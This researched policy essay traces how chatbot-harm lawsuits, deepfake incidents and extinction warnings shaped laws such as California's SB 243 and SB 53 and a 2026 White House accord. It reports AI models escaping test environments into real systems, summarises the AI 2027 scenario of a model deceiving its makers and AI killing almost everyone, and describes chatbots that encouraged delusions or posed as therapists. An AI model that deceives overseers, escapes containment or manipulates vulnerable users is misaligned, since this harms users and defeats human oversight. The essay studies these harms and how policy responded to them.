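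Both families blamed the design of the product more than any single reply. Garcia's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) accused developers of making chatbots seem human to blur fiction and reality, and of releasing them without adequate safety features. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told senators that the company had built its characters to win children's trust and keep them talking. She said that the characters had drawn her son into sexual roleplay, that one had claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist, and that the app had no way to alert an adult when he spoke of suicide. The Raines called their son's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported their claim that OpenAI had brought forward the release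 of GPT-4o to compete with Google, leaving no time for proper safety tests.

These are allegations, and suicide rarely has a single cause. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided what part the chatbot played in Sewell's death. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Adam's death.

Reporters reported the claims about design, but headlines tended to feature the chatbot and the child, as in ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*. Politicians did much the same. Two days after Garcia and Matthew Raine testified in September 2025, the subcommittee's chairman, Senator Josh Hawley, demanded documents from five companies. His office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) quotes him warning that chatbots "pose a grave harm to children".

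### What people searched for

Trippenbach and colleagues examined worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI suicide" peaked in April 2023, after reports of a man's death in Belgium; in October 2024, when Garcia sued; and in August 2025, when the Raines sued. Searches for "AI regulation" also rose during the August 2025 peak. Those searches had barely changed in 2023, when scientists signed a statement on extinction risk and governments met at Bletchley Park to discuss AI safety.

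The timing suggests that Adam's story made people think about regulation, but the evidence is weak. Google Trends shows searches relative to the highest point on the chart, so a line near zero can still represent many searches. Searches for "AI extinction" also rose that August, and Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to the same news. But they date that smaller peak to mid-August, before the Raines sued, so something else may also have raised interest in AI. Search data also can't show which rule people wanted, or whether they wanted one.

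### What California required

State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, California's bill on companion chatbots, in January 2025. That was three months after Garcia sued and seven months before the Raines did, so only Sewell's case could have helped prompt the bill. Adam's case came early enough to affect the final votes.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), applies to systems that respond like a person, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots that businesses use only for customer service and similar tasks. The table lists the law's duties alongside the main complaints and demands in the two lawsuits and Garcia's testimony.

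| Complaint or demand | What SB 243 requires |
|---|---|
| The chatbot seemed human | A notice that it is artificial, if a reasonable person could be misled; known minors always get one |
| It did not direct a suicidal teenager to help | A published protocol for such conversations, including referral to a crisis service |
| It took part in sexual roleplay with a child | Reasonable measures to stop it showing known minors sexual images or directly telling them to engage in sexual conduct |
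| The company marketed it as safe for children | A statement that companion chatbots may not suit some minors |
| Families need a way to hold companies liable | A right for injured people to sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| The company designed it to keep children hooked | A reminder to known minors to take a break, at least every three hours |
| It posed as a licensed therapist | Nothing |
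| The company did not verify ages or get parents' consent | Nothing |
| The company rushed the release and tested too little | Nothing |
| The company used children's conversations to train its models | Nothing |

The crisis protocol addresses almost exactly what Garcia said was missing, and it protects adults as well as children. From July 2027, companies must also report how often they refer users to crisis services, which would give researchers a count that doesn't depend on what newspapers choose to cover. Two other California laws from the same month fill some of the gaps. One prohibits AI systems from implying that they are licensed health professionals, and the other will require app stores and operating systems to tell apps roughly how old a user is.

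SB 243 is much weaker on design. Garcia asked Congress to ban "romantic or sensual" replies to children, but the law still allows a chatbot to tell a 14-year-old that it loves them. She also cited reports that the average Character.AI user spent a little over two hours a day on the app, so on a typical day that user would stop before a three-hour reminder appeared.

An earlier draft of SB 243 would have banned reward systems that encourage addictive use and required regular audits by independent firms, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A coalition led by TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed the bill, and neither measure is in the final law. On the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, he also vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He argued that it could amount to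 a complete ban for minors. Much as with Kefauver's drug bill, legislators proposed measures to address the families' complaint about design, but those measures did not survive the bargaining.

### Does SB 243 count as misdirection?

SB 243 meets the first two conditions. Court papers from before the law record the families' aims, and the searches and Hawley's letters show that the alarm was about suicide and children. Whether it meets the fourth is harder to judge. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) points out that New York had passed similar rules earlier that year, so California might have followed without any pressure from Garcia. But New York also acted after her suit, and neither state had a bill of this kind pending before she sued. Her story probably led to the law, or at least sped it up.

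California's companion chatbot law covers much of what the families set out to expose, so the case is not a good example of misdirection. But the law addresses dangerous conversations better than the business reasons for prolonging them. There is a real risk that people will mistake this partial fix for a complete one, because politicians can now say that California has regulated companion chatbots.

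The new laws did very little for adults whom chatbots harm in other ways. Allan Brooks, a Canadian, came to believe over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. In a complaint published by the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), he blames OpenAI's rushed launch of GPT-4o for the damage to his mental health. SB 243 has no rule about chatbots that encourage delusions. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 percent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent showed explicit signs of suicidal planning. With about 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These are estimates of how many users showed signs of distress, not how many ChatGPT harmed, and it may have helped some of them.

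Proposals in Congress differ in whom they would protect. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 to ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products, so that people of any age could sue over a defective design. The AI LEAD Act is closer to what the families' lawsuits were about.

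### The suits against OpenAI and the end of Character.AI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. All but Arizona's are Republicans. Florida had sued in June, and 42 states led by New York are investigating the company, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

These suits cover much of what SB 243 left out. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT too agreeable and having it imitate compassion so that people would trust it and stay longer. The states also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, problems that affect adults too. They didn't need a new AI law to sue, because state consumer protection laws already forbid companies to mislead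 customers about a product's safety. New Mexico had won $942 million from Meta this way.

Some of the states went well beyond chatbots and children, asking the courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) quotes Idaho's complaint, which lists "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" alongside the deaths of loved ones. Trippenbach and colleagues had hoped that anger over near harms could build support for such broader demands. So far these are only requests, and a consumer protection case about what OpenAI told its customers may be a poor basis for limits on research.

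OpenAI replied that its protections for young people are among the best in the industry and that it wants rules for every company. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, though the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its safeguards didn't work as intended. The company will probably also argue that ChatGPT's replies are protected speech and that the people who came to harm were already in crisis.

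Character.AI filed for bankruptcy two days before the states sued OpenAI. Garcia alone doesn't seem to explain the bankruptcy. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) cites "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that lists high costs first and potential liabilities from lawsuits second. The company had also stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, which probably hurt its revenue. When it filed, the company expected to complete a sale by early December and said it would close the platform if it received no suitable bid. It told users that its privacy policy still protected their information and that they could delete their accounts.

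### Fake sexual images

In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used an AI app to turn ordinary photos of her and her friends into fake nudes and shared them on Snapchat. Her mother spent months trying to get the pictures removed, and Snapchat acted only after Senator Ted Cruz's office called. That month, girls at a New Jersey high school, including Francesca Mani, also 14, found that boys had done the same to them. In January 2024 fake sexual images of Taylor Swift drew tens of millions of views on X.

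The families asked for those responsible to be punished and for a quick way to get images taken down. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 provides both. The act made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether real or made with AI, with up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026 platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a requirement enforced by the Federal Trade Commission.

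The Act therefore addresses exactly the harm the story exposed, and that harm was common. In 2019, the company Deeptrace classed 96 percent of the deepfake videos it found online as non-consensual pornography. In a 2025 survey by Thorn, a child protection group, about one in eight young Americans said they knew someone who had been targeted with fake nudes.

There is also fairly good evidence that the stories made a difference. Federal bills against sharing real intimate images had failed since 2016, although nearly every state had its own law. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced their bill in June 2024, and the House passed it the following April by 409 votes to 2. Support from Melania Trump and several large platforms helped. Fear of AI thus also secured the rule on real images that campaigners had wanted for years.

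The Act doesn't restrict the apps that make the images. Around New Year 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot built into X, produced huge numbers of sexualised pictures of women and some of children, and the Act placed no duty on a company for supplying the generator. It also doesn't let victims sue, though the Senate passed a bill to allow that in 2024 and again in January 2026. Civil liberties groups warn that the 48-hour deadline and the lack of a penalty for false requests will lead platforms to remove lawful images without checking.

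### Fake candidates

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a phone call in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned it. After reporters identified him, he said he had wanted to alert the country to the danger and prompt regulation. By then he had reason to claim a good motive, so his statement is poor evidence of his intent. The Federal Communications Commission did act, ruling within three weeks of the calls that a 1991 law on automated calls already covered AI voices. It later fined him $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of state charges in 2025.

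Texas and California passed the first laws against election deepfakes in 2019. Few states followed until 2023, but by late 2025, 28 states had such laws. Most ban deceptive fakes of candidates in the weeks before a vote or require a label. Courts have been sceptical of these laws. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws from 2024 after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued.

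Researchers who looked for the effects of deepfakes in 2024 found little.

- Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from elections around the world. Half were not meant to deceive, and they judged that the makers of the deceptive ones could have produced similar content cheaply without AI.
- Sam Stockwell and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute found 27 fakes that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections, and no evidence that they had changed a result.
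- The News Literacy Project, which teaches people to check the news, found that AI had produced about 6 percent of roughly 1,000 false claims it collected about the American election.

These studies would miss a fake that circulated in private messages or in a small local race, and the laws may have deterred some people from making fakes. The technology has also improved greatly since 2024, and CyberScoop reports that campaigns now use deepfakes of their opponents. Still, a fake of a famous politician attracts thousands of people who want to expose it, which doesn't happen when the victim is a schoolgirl.

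The election laws are not misdirected, since they address the deepfakes of candidates that reporters had warned about. Those warnings probably led to the laws, as few legislators had shown any interest before them. The better criticism is that the laws are disproportionate, because on the evidence from 2024, about half the states restricted political speech to prevent a harm that had hardly appeared. Legislators will look farsighted, though, if a deepfake swings a close election in 2028.

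### Wrong answers about voting

Chatbots can also mislead voters without anyone intending it. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) contrasted "spectacular hypothetical harms" with the hundreds of small mistakes found when researchers and election officials questioned five AI models. Four of the five wrongly said that Nevadans could not register in the last weeks before an election, according to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*. Nevada has allowed registration on election day since 2019.

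Chatbots were still making such mistakes before the midterm elections of 2026, when many more people relied on them:

| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation | Questions about voting in selected states | 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, outdated or wrong; 12% could seriously mislead |
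| Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* | More than 3,000 guides from six chatbots, for addresses in every county | 48% failed to give the congressional district; one listed a Senate race that did not exist |

ChatGPT invented the Senate race in Missouri, while Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. OpenAI and Anthropic had both promoted partnerships to supply their chatbots with trusted election information, but Schaul and Duncan found that the chatbots still made significant errors. They often relied on inaccurate websites that seemed to have been written with help from AI.

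Chatbots did rather better with deliberate lies. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that they debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. One expert thought a teacher would be delighted if students using a search engine did as well.

Election deepfake laws don't cover a chatbot that gives a voter the wrong deadline, because they apply to fake images, video or audio, and usually only if someone intended to deceive. Yet such a mistake can keep a person from voting. States United's *AI and Elections* describes how someone who gets the wrong year's rules, or another state's, may miss the registration date or go to the wrong polling place. If 100,000 people each asked one question of chatbots as unreliable as those in ISD's test, about 12,000 would get an answer that could seriously mislead them. Each would see that answer alone, whereas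 reporters and officials exposed the fake Biden call within a day.

But this evidence doesn't show that legislators picked the wrong danger, because the deepfake studies looked for effects on real elections, while the chatbot tests measured only errors. None of those tests followed voters to find out who believed an answer, checked it elsewhere or stayed at home. A survey after the next election could ask people who didn't vote whether they had relied on a chatbot for the date or place of voting, and compare what it told them with the official rules.

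## Warnings of AI catastrophe and what governments did with them

The parents who sued chatbot companies could describe a death that had already happened, but people who warn that AI might wipe out humanity are describing something that hasn't. Most of them also want companies to slow down or stop, which asks much more of companies than adopting a crisis protocol.

### Two warnings and a summit

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter that more than 30,000 people eventually signed. The signatories called on every AI lab to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. They also wanted outside audits, official tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on AI output and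 liability for harm. Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, had registered a new AI company two weeks before the letter was published. No leading lab announced a pause.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who laid the foundations of modern AI, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposed no policy. That probably made it easier to sign, but it also left governments free to choose their own response.

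President Biden started by getting seven companies to promise the White House, in July 2023, that they would have outsiders test their models before release and would develop watermarks. On October 30 he signed an executive order, the Executive Office of the President's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The order adopted several of the letter's smaller requests but not the pause. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

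When Biden signed the order, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that he and Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed said that if Biden had not been worried about AI already, he "saw plenty more to worry about". The evidence that the film influenced policy is much weaker than it is for *WarGames* and Reagan. Biden had met AI executives in May, the film opened on July 12, and by July 21 the White House had announced that it was drafting an order. Reed also mentioned that Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard cloned voices. The film may have deepened his concern, but nobody has linked it to a particular clause of the order.

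Two days after the order, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it committed them to little beyond further talks. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test new models with the companies' consent. But at the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and within months both countries had removed "safety" from their institutes' names.

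### California tries twice

The warnings came closest to producing a strict American law in California. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, so some of the people behind the extinction statement also helped produce the bill. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train.

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review article, explains why requiring models to meet both a computing threshold and a dollar threshold was a weakness. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security had projected that the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. A model of the same size would then have cost too little for the law to cover it. Officials could have changed the computing threshold from 2027,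 but not lowered the dollar threshold. An early draft had also covered any model likely to perform as well as those above the threshold, but that clause was dropped after technology companies and trade associations objected.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, citing its narrowness as a reason. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. This is a reasonable worry about part-for-whole substitution. But OpenAI, Google, Meta and several senior Democrats in Congress had also opposed the bill, so he may have had other reasons that he didn't state.

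Wiener introduced another bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Publish one and follow it |
| Means of shutting the model down | Required | Not required |
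| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of mass harm | Banned | Not banned |
| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

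SB 53 still addresses the danger its supporters had in mind, so it isn't misdirected. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it covers models that escape their developers' control. But the law is weak, because the largest companies were already publishing safety plans, and the state can fine a developer for breaking its plan but can't stop a release.

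### A scenario and a book

In April 2025 a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about an invented American company. AI takes over the company's research, and each model builds a better successor. China steals one of the models, so American officials are afraid to slow down even after they find signs that the newest model is deceiving its makers. Readers choose between two endings. In one, the race goes on and AI kills almost everyone. In the other, the company stops and goes back to a model it can oversee, and a small committee is left with enormous power.

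*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, presents its scenario as a forecast and proposes no legislation. Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if it had to, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." In the scenario, the fear of falling behind China leads to the catastrophe. Vance had stressed competition before, and one interview is weak evidence of what influenced him, but it shows that a reader can follow a warning closely and still come away with more reason to hurry.

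In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that nobody knows how to give a superhuman AI the goals its makers intend, so whoever builds one will lose control of it and everyone, American and Chinese alike, will die. They called for a worldwide treaty to halt the development of more powerful models, with international monitoring of advanced chips and military force against data centres that defy the ban. The book became a bestseller, but no government adopted the proposal. The closest thing to it in Washington came a year later, when Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

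### Three weeks in September 2026

Sanders was responding to Jacob Coxon, whose resignation post drew over 110 million views. Coxon, 27, had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on the stage of training in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. On September 8 he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He also wrote that people in the industry believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and this claim drew the most attention.

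*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, though he didn't call it fake. He said researchers who see the danger carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He wanted the companies to coordinate, but not to settle such questions among themselves, according to *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* (Kanchwala, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

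Within a week, the heads of AI companies were calling for international cooperation to slow development (Tribe, 2026, *Should we put the brakes on AI?*). Anthropic had already asked in June for arrangements that would let developers slow down or pause together, according to London Mercury's *AI firm urges coordinated slowdown if risks become too high*.

Trump rejected the idea. On September 14 he called the fears a hoax and part of a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also questioned why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies, and argued that any slowdown would squander the American lead over China (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). His adviser David Sacks suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major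 players*).

Two weeks later Trump met the heads of the same companies and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

1. Internal controls watch a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including any help it could give with biological, chemical or computer attacks.
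2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duty. Its only mention of future laws is that they may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility. Mascellino reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety.

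The accord covers models that escape human control, which is a large part of what Coxon feared. But he blamed the race between companies, and nothing in the accord slows it. He also thought companies should not make these decisions alone, whereas the accord has each company report to its own board. California's chatbot law similarly did not address business incentives.

Coxon's resignation may not have been the main reason for the accord. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, and Meta had reported a similar incident. In the accord, the companies promised that their models would not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. This promise matches the incidents more closely than it matches anything in Coxon's posts, as Birkland's theory of focusing events would predict. An alarmed public gave the White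 House a reason to act within weeks.

### Did the warnings draw governments away from present harms?

In June 2023, *Nature*'s editors made the best-known case that talk of an all-powerful machine draws attention away from the damage AI already does. They also argued that it lets company executives dominate the debate about regulation. That August, in *Scientific American*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender listed harms they thought legislators were missing, including wrongful arrests, wider surveillance, defamation and fake pornography. They accused AI companies of using reports about "existential risk" to steer regulators towards imaginary scenarios, and wanted policy to rest on research into what current systems do to people. In *‘Will AI Kill Us All?’ Is the Wrong Question to Ask*, Cheng (2026) makes a version of this argument about Coxon, writing that the industry needs oversight more than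 another debate about extinction, though Coxon would probably have agreed that it needs oversight.

The philosopher Huw Price replied to *Nature* in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He argues, from a principle of risk management, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while their engineers put the real chance at about one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price treats that as a crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that could cause human extinction. Anyone who dismisses the danger therefore has to be almost certain that it won't happen, and he doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to be that certain. He sees no reason to choose between near and distant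 risks, since good rules have to deal with both.

Hubinger's figure of 10 percent is a million times higher than one in ten million, though the comparison is loose because his figure is a risk per decade and the other is a risk per flight. Even if his estimate is too high by a factor of a thousand, the danger would still far exceed Price's threshold. But Price's principle covers only when a government should take a risk seriously, not how much of a legislature's time the risk should get or whether attention to extinction has displaced anything.

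The laws mostly count against the claim that talk of extinction displaced attention to present harms. Biden's order came at the height of the extinction debate, yet it also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that autumn about hypothetical dangers diverting legislators, but she called the order quite comprehensive. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks, Newsom signed 17 other AI bills, including laws on sexual deepfakes, election fakes and digital copies of performers. If talk of extinction had dominated the legislature's agenda, SB 1047 should have done better than the bills about present harms.

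There is no sign of a loss in funding either. The Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's group $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much a year. Its support for DAIR rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so the August figures may reflect decisions made before the warnings. In November 2023, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" also rose after the spring of 2023, but interest in AI in general was growing then, and these searches might have risen more without the warnings.

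Britain is the best example for those who argue that warnings of catastrophe divert attention from present harms. Of the four discussions of risk at the Bletchley summit, three covered misuse, sudden leaps in ability and loss of control, and only one covered effects on society. While officials were preparing the summit, the government disbanded the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had worked on bias in algorithms. When ministers renamed the AI safety institute in 2025, they announced that it would not work on bias. None of this proves that work on bias would have received more money without the warnings. The summit's organisers had argued that an international meeting should take up risks that cross borders and leave the rest to domestic regulators. That is sensible as long as those regulators have the staff and powers to do the work.

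Washington has tended to drop the two sets of concerns together. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he ended both the reports on dangerous models and the instructions on discrimination. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that at the signing of the accord Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. A government with that preference is likely to neglect biased hiring software whether or not anyone warns of extinction.

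### Did the warnings speed AI up?

*Nature*'s editors also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and drives countries to compete for it. If so, people who spread that image in the hope of slowing AI development have had the opposite effect.

There is good evidence, much of it in their own words, that warnings of catastrophe influenced the founders of the leading AI companies. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later, in an email made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from building it, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate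 AGI than anyone else", because he had interested Altman and many others in artificial general intelligence, helped DeepMind get funding and mattered in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but other accounts confirm that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Jaan Tallinn, who funds research on existential risk, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

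These people believed the warning and concluded that a careful builder should build the technology before a careless one did. Reagan reacted similarly to *The Day After*, which left him depressed about nuclear war and keener on missile defence. Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the historian Jill Lepore's criticism of this reasoning. She says the industry's advocates call the technology incredibly dangerous and also insist that they must build it themselves, as fast as possible. The warnings were not the only reason the industry developed, however. Google had a large AI laboratory by 2011, and the technical breakthroughs of the next few years would have drawn companies in anyway.

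There is much less evidence about how the warnings affected investors. Sceptics have long suspected that companies talk of extinction to make their products seem powerful. Coxon denied doing this. Anthropic's leaked prospectus of September 2026 described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But American companies have to disclose serious risks before they sell shares, so Anthropic may have included the warning to prevent lawsuits. Microsoft reportedly committed $10 billion to OpenAI in January 2023, before either of that year's warnings, when ChatGPT was already a success. Marc Andreessen, one of the industry's most prominent investors, thinks the warnings are nonsense.

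*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is the clearest example of a warning about AI that attracted investment. Aschenbrenner predicted superintelligence within the decade, described the danger of losing control of it, and urged the United States to secure its laboratories and stay ahead of China. He then started an investment fund, which a year later was managing more than $1.5 billion. His investors didn't misunderstand him, because he had asked for an American lead rather than a general slowdown.

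Countries were competing over AI before the warnings of 2023. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In May 2024, after months of forums at which technology executives and their critics discussed AI's dangers, a group of senators led by Chuck Schumer recommended at least $32 billion a year in public spending on AI. The senators took that figure from a federal commission's 2021 report, so the proposal to spend that much predates the warnings.

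The warnings may still have intensified the rivalry, because they raise the value of coming first. In May 2023 Altman proposed to the Senate that a federal agency license the most powerful models, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a matter of national security. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that this lets the administration treat any slowdown as a strategic danger. Three days after the accord, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump would not cooperate with Beijing on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

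But Trump fits *Nature*'s theory poorly. He calls the danger a hoax, so warnings about it can hardly be why he is racing. Basu attributes his enthusiasm to other things, such as a booming stock market, huge construction projects and a contest with China that America seems to be winning. Trump did adopt one of the warners' words. On the day of the accord he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the term Coxon had used three weeks earlier for what he feared.

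## Killer robot stories and AI that helps choose targets

Nobody has built the superintelligence that Coxon warned about, but armed forces already use AI to find people and buildings to attack. Most public debate about this has focused on "killer robots", which diplomats at the United Nations (UN) have discussed for more than ten years. Some researchers think this focus has drawn attention away from software that proposes targets for a person to approve.

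Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human approval. It needn't look like a robot or even use AI. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli munition that can circle over an area and search for radar signals. The Harpy compares the signals it finds with a stored library of those from enemy air defences, and dives at the source of a match. People decide that enemy radars are fair targets, but the Harpy picks which one to attack.

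A decision-support system gives information to people, who then decide. It may flag a vehicle in drone video, predict where troops will move, or recommend a building to bomb. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) points out that autonomous weapons operate only during the attack, while decision support can also influence the earlier stages, when officers draw up target lists.

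An autonomous weapon that mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier will attack it, whereas if a decision-support system makes the same mistake, somebody still has a chance to notice. But people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and an officer who approves every target on the list provides no protection against these mistakes. The officers in *WarGames* nearly made the same kind of mistake when they trusted their screens.

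### Slaughterbots and the Terminator

Human Rights Watch put "killer robots" in the title of a 2012 report that called for a ban, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups, started the next year. Human Rights Watch objected to machines that select whom to kill without human control. It also objected to weapons with a human supervisor if the supervision was so limited that the machine effectively operated alone.

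Stuart Russell, an AI scientist at Berkeley, made the roughly eight-minute film *Slaughterbots* (2017) with the Future of Life Institute. In the film, a salesman shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Swarms of the drones kill senators, and then students who had shared a political video. Russell appears at the end to say that the technology already exists and that "the window to act is closing fast".

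The film's makers wanted a treaty to ban such weapons before anyone mass-produced them. They released the film in November 2017, the week the UN's expert group on the subject first met, and campaigners showed it to delegates in Geneva. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, objected that armies could develop defences against small drones and that a treaty wouldn't stop terrorists from building their own. Russell and his colleagues replied that terrorists would find it much harder to get millions of these drones if no government allowed factories to make them.

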